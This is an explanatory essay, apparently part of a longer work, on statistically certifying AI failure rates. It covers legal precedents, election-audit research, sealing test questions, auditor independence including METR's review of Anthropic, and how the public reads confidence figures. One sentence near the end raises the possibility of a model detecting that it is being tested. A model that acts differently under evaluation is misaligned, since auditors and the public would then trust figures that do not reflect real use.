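A few questions decide these disputes, and an AI auditor can prepare for them. One is whether the sample was really random. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Maxmed Healthcare, Inc. v. Burwell* (2016), Medicare reviewers denied 39 of 40 claims from the home health company Maxmed and demanded $773,967. Maxmed objected that the reviewers hadn't documented the random numbers they used, according to Werfel's *Court Decision Overpayment Determination Statistical Sampling* (2017), but it lost. McKnight's reports another case in which a company facing a demand of roughly $5 million objected to the "seed", the number that starts a computer's random draw, and also lost. An auditor can avoid this argument by publishing the seed and the program, just as election officials publish their dice rolls.

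Another question is whether someone fixed the method beforehand. This helps, but Barr's two-out-of-three rule was a fixed procedure and still a bad one.

The other side must also be able to check the work. In an AI audit, that means access to every test trial, the automated judge's verdicts and the human labels. Auditors have good reasons to keep test questions secret, but a court can let the parties' experts see them and forbid the experts to share them.

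Finally, the inference has to fit the legal question. A sample of 299 conversations can support a claim about a chatbot's failure rate, so it is the right evidence in a dispute over whether the developer broke a contract that promised a rate below 1%. It can't establish what the chatbot told a particular patient in March.

### The Daubert standard

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's testimony. The Supreme Court set out factors for that decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. The factors are flexible, so a judge may admit testimony based on a method that falls short on one of them.

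A sampling audit's error rate is a strength in court, because the audit keeps the chance of false certification below a stated limit, such as 5%. Many kinds of expert can't give such a limit for their methods. An opposing lawyer would challenge the parts of the audit without a known error rate, such as the match between the test questions and real ones or the accuracy of the automated grader. Jurors may also mistake the 5% limit for the chatbot's failure rate.

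Evidence that a judge admits may still fail to convince the jury. Tyson never asked for a *Daubert* hearing, so the jury heard the workers' experts. Their figures supported about $6.7 million, but the jury awarded $2.9 million.

When the birth defects case went back to an appeals court, the judges asked for evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk. If 3 in 1,000 babies have a certain defect without the drug and 5 in 1,000 have it when the mother took the drug, the drug causes two of every five cases among exposed babies, so any one child's defect probably has another cause. If the rate among exposed babies is 7 in 1,000, the drug causes four of every seven cases, so it probably caused any one child's defect. Not every court requires doubling, but even an accurate rate may not prove what happened to one person.

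### A guide mistaken for a test

The four-fifths rule in hiring shows how a familiar number can come to be treated as a legal limit. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as a guide to which employers deserved a closer look. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of a discriminatory effect if it was below 80% of the highest group's rate. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps could also count, and larger ones might not if they were based on small numbers. The Supreme Court has treated the rule as only a rule of thumb, but employers and software companies often present 80% as the legal limit.

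The four-fifths rule would make a poor statistical test because it ignores sample size. Suppose an employer hires 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The women's hiring rate is 83% of the men's, which satisfies the rule, yet chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times. Another employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is only 60%, which fails the rule, but if the employer had picked the eight people at random, women would have got three or fewer of the jobs about a third of the time.

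A good overall result isn't a complete defense either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black candidates passed a state's written test at about 68% of the rate of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that this overall result was a defense. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law protects each person the test excluded. An AI developer who answers a lawsuit with "our failure rate is below 1%" makes much the same argument as Connecticut.

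### Whether a certificate is a defence in the United States

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morton-Norwich Products, Inc.* (1978), a criminal case about gauze pads. The maker labelled the pads sterile because random samples had passed the official sterility test, but government analysts later found mould in other pads from one lot. The company argued that testing a pad destroys it, so "sterile" could only mean that a sample had passed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York convicted the company on the two counts involving that lot. The judge wrote that a doctor or nurse who reads "sterile" expects no contamination at all, and that the law imposed absolute liability. He admitted that this standard is difficult or impossible to meet in normal manufacturing.

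That case was decided under a strict food and drug law, and most lawsuits over AI would follow other rules, but it still suggests that developers should word their claims carefully. "Fails less than 1% of the time in this setting" can remain true after someone is hurt, whereas a court could reject "certified safe" as it did "sterile".

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care. Meeting a recognised standard is generally evidence of care, but a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more. Product liability law treats compliance with safety regulations in much the same way, though courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. To decide whether a design is defective, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Some states, including Texas and Colorado, presume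 in the maker's favour if a product met certain government standards, though the injured person can rebut this. A private auditor's certificate wouldn't by itself create this presumption.

Legislatures can protect makers of approved products from some lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many claims under state law, because Congress had written a clause to that effect. An AI certificate would need a similar clause to offer the same protection.

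The certificate could also be used against the developer, since it shows that the developer expected some failures. A case over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could burst into flames in a rear-end collision, shows how a jury can react to such evidence. The jury heard that Ford knew of the danger from crash tests and could have fixed it for a few dollars a car. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

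But Ford knew about a particular flaw and a cheap remedy, whereas a developer who knows only that the failure rate is below 1% knows much less. The records behind the certificate create more legal risk than the certificate itself. If the audit allowed three failures in a larger sample and two of them concerned drug doses, a lawyer will ask what the developer did about them. Avoiding tests so that no such records exist would be a mistake, because developers are also liable for dangers they should have discovered, and a company that never tested will struggle to show that it was careful.

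### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European developers will find it harder to defend themselves by showing they were careful. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it explicitly covers software, including AI. It also covers psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) says that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and that the old rules still apply to products that reached the market before then. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of the states had published draft laws in June.

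Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Missing a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product is defective, while meeting one counts in the manufacturer's favour but doesn't create a presumption that the product is free of defects. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect results from obeying the law, but that defence wouldn't help here, because a rule that permits a failure rate of up to 1% doesn't require any system to fail.

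A developer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge when the product was on sale. A certificate could undermine this defence, because a developer whose auditor counted failures of the same kind can hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

A product's failure rate can help determine whether it is defective. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat every pacemaker in a group with an abnormally high risk of failure as defective, without proof that a given patient's device was faulty. An AI developer could use a certificate to argue that its system is no worse than normal, but a patient could use the same kind of statistics to argue the opposite.

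### A harmful answer within the stated rate

In the hospital example, the chatbot passed 299 trials without a failure, and its certificate puts the failure rate below 1%. The true rate is 0.5%, so it gives about 5,000 bad answers in a million. A patient on a blood thinner asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that she can. She takes it and suffers internal bleeding, but the certificate is still correct because the true failure rate is below 1%.

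Suppose 3% of such patients would have a bleed over the same period without the bad advice, and 10% do if they follow it. Her risk more than tripled, so there is about a 70% chance that the advice caused her bleed. This calculation uses the log of her conversation, not the certificate.

If the log is missing, the certificate could mislead the court. If the 0.5% rate of bad advice among patients applies to her question, fewer than 2% of those who bleed had received it. The developer's lawyer might use this to argue that she probably misremembers the answer. Under the EU directive, she can ask the court to order disclosure once she has made a plausible case, and if the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. American judges can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep.

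In an American negligence case, much would depend on what the developer could have done to prevent the harm. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 yearly failures involve combinations of drugs. A filter that sends these questions to a pharmacist would cost €100,000 a year and prevent 400 of the failures, which cause €1,000 of harm each on average, or €400,000 in total. A jury could well find the developer negligent for leaving the filter out, even though the system was within its limit. The same filter would support a claim that the design was defective. If no affordable improvement existed and the developer had tested carefully, the patient might well lose both claims.

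Her case looks stronger in Europe, provided that the chatbot reached the market under the new rules, because she doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. People can reasonably expect a hospital's chatbot not to recommend a well-known dangerous combination. The developer would reply that nurses make mistakes too and that nobody can expect perfection from a system with a published failure rate, but her argument seems better. It is still uncertain how judges will apply the directive to a system that is usually right, because its rules are only now taking effect.

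A regulator can be right to allow the chatbot even if the developer has to pay for the harm it causes. With the earlier figures of €2 saved per answer and €200 lost per failure, a system that fails 0.5% of the time saves twice as much as it costs, so the developer and the hospital could compensate everyone it harmed and still save money. If the certificate were a complete defence, they would keep all the savings and the injured patients would bear the losses.

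## The public: what makes a statistical check believed

An injured patient who sues can ask a court to order the developer to hand over its records. Other people who read a certificate have to decide whether to believe it without seeing those records.

A check is sound if its stated chance of error is right, and verifiable if outsiders can see enough to confirm that. An auditor who ran 299 trials properly but published only the word "passed" would have a sound check that no outsider could verify. Whether people believe a check is a separate matter. Many Americans trusted the Literary Digest poll of 1936, which was badly unsound. Most of the evidence on what makes people believe a check comes from elections.

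### What audits do to voters' confidence

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in a YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some people read nothing more, and others also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two further groups learned that the audit's count differed from the original, by 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

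Telling people only that an audit had taken place did not measurably change their confidence. Telling them the size of the discrepancy made them slightly more confident that the candidate with the most votes had won. The estimated effects were 0.060 for the small discrepancy and 0.055 for the large one, each only a little over twice its standard error. No version measurably increased confidence that the election was accurate and secure, or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. Two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, so chance may explain part of this small effect.

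In the second experiment, each person compared two imaginary counties three times and chose the one whose result inspired more confidence. The counties' audits differed in size, in who ran them, in how many miscounted ballots they found and in whether anyone published the results. Publication mattered most, and people strongly preferred audits with publicly posted results and were most put off by audits whose results stayed secret. They also preferred checking 10% of ballots to checking 1%, and an outside contractor to state or local officials. Whether the auditors found 0, 10 or 100 miscounted ballots made no consistent difference.

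This is encouraging for an AI auditor who has to report a few failures. But people chose between imaginary audits, so we can't tell from their choices how much a real one would reassure them.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about elections than about audits. Most Democrats thought officials miscount fewer than 1% of ballots. Only 13% of Republicans agreed; most put the figure above 5%. On audits, they disagreed mainly about outside contractors, whom Republicans and independents preferred and Democrats distrusted. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the partisan reviews of the 2020 result in Arizona and Wisconsin. In Arizona, Republican legislators had hired a company called Cyber Ninjas for the review. A bad audit can be worse than none, since the harms of sham reviews listed by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) include lost trust in election results.

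A good audit's effect on confidence may also be narrow. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports an experiment in which people saw a graphic about either one jurisdiction's audit or recycling. Every version of the audit graphic raised confidence in that jurisdiction's elections, but the effect seemed limited to those elections. Verified Voting (2025), which promotes risk-limiting audits, cites a national survey in which 61% of voters wanted them in their state after learning about them and 14% didn't. The survey shows demand for audits, but voters who want an audit may still reject its result.

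Efficient audits check so few ballots that voters may find them unconvincing. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) studied 105 people in the United States, who felt less confident when told how many ballots an audit had checked. At a 20% margin, a polling audit needs about 153 ballots on average, which looks tiny beside 5 million votes.

An AI audit's sample would look just as small, since 299 trials are 0.03% of a million questions a year. The auditor could explain the sample size with Stark's soup analogy, or run more trials than the calculation requires. If 3,000 trials are feasible, they may be worth running partly for credibility. If none fails, they also lower the upper confidence bound to 0.1%.

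### Georgia's hand count

In November 2020 Georgia held its first statewide risk-limiting audit and chose to audit the presidential contest. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of 5 million, a margin of roughly 0.3%. For a race this close, a ballot-polling audit with a 5% risk limit would have needed more than 600,000 ballots on average, and officials counted every ballot by hand instead.

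The hand count confirmed that Biden had won, by 12,284 votes. It also led officials to more than 5,000 votes missing from the original results in four counties, because workers had left some ballots unscanned and had not uploaded the results from some memory cards. Those votes reduced Biden's lead but were far too few to change the winner. A machine recount, which Trump requested, then put the margin at 11,779 votes.

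The audit had therefore found mistakes and confirmed the winner. Even so, in January 2021 Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, and said he wanted to "find 11,780 votes".

It is hard to tell how many other minds the count changed, because Georgians heard about it alongside a recount, lawsuits and the president's claims of fraud. Nationally, the doubts lasted. According to Jaffe and colleagues, more than half of the Republican candidates in the 2022 midterm elections had questioned the 2020 result. An earlier survey experiment, *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, found that such claims reduce confidence, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump.

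States conduct and report election audits very differently, and nobody compiles the results in one place. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) therefore had to collect results from across the country for *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, which appeared more than four years after the election.

People also trust a process more when it is closer to them. In a pre-election survey described by the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, 38% of people were very confident that officials would count their own vote as intended, but only 15% were very confident about votes nationwide. Patients might likewise trust a check by their own hospital's doctors more than one by a distant institute, though that is a guess.

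### What outsiders can watch

The US Election Assistance Commission (2024) writes that a strong audit can remove the need to trust machines or people implicitly. This requires a trustworthy paper trail and an audit that people can watch. According to the Brennan Center's *Post-Election Audits*, risk-limiting audits typically take place in public. An AI auditor could copy much of the procedure that observers watch.

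| What observers of an election audit can see | Closest equivalent in an AI audit | What outsiders still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Officials publish subtotals before the draw | The developer publishes a fingerprint of the exact system before the draw | The system itself |
| A list of all ballot containers and their sizes | A description of the setting, with the number of questions of each kind | The questions |
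| People roll dice in public | People roll dice in public | Nothing |
| Anyone can run the program that picks the ballots | Anyone can run the program that picks the questions | Nothing about the draw |
| Members of rival parties read the ballots together | Reviewers chosen by the developer and by patients' groups judge the same answers separately | Answers that are private or dangerous |

In Colorado, the main parties nominate the members of the audit boards. Reviewers chosen the same way for an AI audit would disagree more often, because a harmful answer is harder to define than a vote. The audit plan could count an answer as a failure if either reviewer does. This protects patients, but it lets a hostile reviewer fail any system, so the audit also needs a written rule for judging answers and someone to hear appeals.

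#### Sealing the questions

Election officials can show ballots to observers, but test questions lose much of their value once a developer can train on them. The auditor can partly solve this problem by sealing the questions first.

Suppose the auditor numbers 10,000 questions, attaches a long random code to each, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each question and its code combined. Without the code, nobody can check a guessed question against its fingerprint. Dice rolls then determine which 299 questions the auditor uses. After the audit, the auditor releases those 299 with their codes. Anyone can recompute their fingerprints and confirm that nobody replaced or edited a question after the draw. The other 9,701 stay secret for later audits.

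The fingerprints don't show that the questions were good. An auditor who filled the pool with easy questions would pass all of these checks. Outsiders who have promised confidentiality should therefore read a random sample of the pool. If they read 59 questions and find all of them suitable, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the pool is unsuitable. Only cleared reviewers could do any of this checking for questions about biological weapons, which nobody should release even afterwards.

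The auditor should also publish the plan before the draw, including the limit, the number of trials and the rule for failures. Otherwise a developer might persuade the auditor to drop a failed trial by arguing that the question was unfair. If the developer can get one failure dropped, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 20% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

#### A second auditor

A second auditor could start by rereading the first auditor's work. Under the zero-failure rule, a single overlooked failure changes the result. An auditor who rereads a random 59 of the 299 answers has an 80% chance of missing that failure, so rereading all of them makes sense.

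The second auditor could also draw new questions and run another 299 trials. If the system has to pass both times, one that fails 1% of the time will be certified only about once in 400 audits. But a good system with a failure rate of 0.1% will also pass less often, 55% of the time instead of 74% with one auditor. Both results also have to be public. If the developer can hire two auditors and show only the better result, the chance of certifying a system that fails 1% of the time rises from about 5% to almost 10%.

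These calculations assume that the auditors don't make the same mistakes. If both rely on the same AI judge, both will miss the failures it misses, so the second auditor should use a different judge and write the new questions independently. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

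### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on what makes a check believable comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. At those plants, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants responded by polluting less.

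The changes were introduced together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. A regulator could adopt all of them for AI by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors at random and having someone else repeat part of each audit. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can audit an advanced model, and choosing at random among two or three of them would change little.

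American accounting took a different route after Enron collapsed. Companies still pay their auditors, but since 2002 a committee of the board of directors, rather than the managers, has had to hire them. Some of the conflict of interest remains, but a public oversight board with legal powers now inspects the audit firms' work.

### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies have so far largely set the terms of outsiders' access themselves. From August to October 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the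 work. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can't verify most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the evaluators, Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose the redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted evidence, and they published a table of important evidence that they could and couldn't discuss.

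Anthropic gave METR a serious reason for withholding the material. Publishing it could have helped other developers move faster, and so might have added to the acceleration that METR was studying. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions malicious actors and commercial secrets, and presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for full publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

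Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had made the opposing argument weeks earlier, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but the redactions prevent other experts from assessing it.

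#### Whether METR is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

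METR's findings are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

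The terms have improved too. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto under the arrangement announced in October. This change is important because a right of veto weakens every review published under it, even if the company never uses it. When a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows.

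Gyges is right that the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's goodwill, however honest METR is. A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw, and let a public authority decide disputes over redactions.

A certificate about a failure rate would need far less secrecy than METR's assessment, because the plan, the confidence bound and the numbers of trials and failures reveal almost nothing about how a developer trains its models. An auditor should therefore insist on the right to publish these and the other basic fields of Kaur's reporting form, whatever the result, and can decline the job if the developer refuses.

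### A board to set the rules

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent body to write and update the methods for AI audits. The paper argues that publishing more standards without such a body could do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies would face more and more inconsistent rules. It draws on aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicines, where institutions oversee the rules as practice changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology lists a similar option for elections, in which a federal agency or private body would draft audit standards.

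For sampling audits, a board could approve plans, decide what counts as one trial and test the automated judges. It could also keep a public register of every audit that begins, including those that end in rejection. The register would help readers estimate how many bad systems developers submit, which no single certificate can show. If only 60 of 1,000 systems passed the 299-trial test, many of those certificates could be false, but far fewer could be if 700 passed.

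A board could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, which was the complaint about the European committee on AI standards. Public minutes and members from outside the industry would help. Cotra raises a different problem, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for loss of control, which researchers have no settled way to measure. A board can't fix that by writing a standard, but it could start with failures people already know how to count, such as wrong advice about drug doses.

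### How people read the number

A precise figure can reassure people more than it should. A patient told that a chatbot's failure rate is "below 1% with 95% confidence" may remember only that it is "99% safe". The confidence level accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for questions that don't resemble real use or for a model that detects it is being tested.

The review of earlier studies found that experts misread confidence levels too, and even an everyday percentage can confuse people. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what that forecast means. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast.

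People had trouble working out what the 30% was a percentage of, and a certificate has two percentages, one about the chatbot's answers and one about the auditor's test. Jaffe and colleagues faced a similar combination in their survey and avoided describing errors as a percentage of a percentage of ballots, because people are notoriously bad at judging such figures.

Leaving the numbers out wouldn't solve the problem. A buyer who reads only "certified safe" may expect no failures at all, much like a doctor using the "sterile" gauze pads. It would be better to use counts and to put the limits of the test right beside them:

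> We tested this version of the chatbot on 299 randomly chosen questions in English and found no harmful answers. If it gave a harmful answer to 1 question in 100, about 5 in 100 such tests would miss the problem. We did not test it in Welsh.

It is unclear whether patients would understand this text, but the regulator could find out cheaply by showing it to half of a group of patients and showing the other half the usual sentence about 95% confidence. It could then ask both halves how many harmful answers the chatbot might give in a million, and whether the certificate covers a question in Welsh. The better wording is the one whose readers answer more of these questions correctly, even if they trust the chatbot less.
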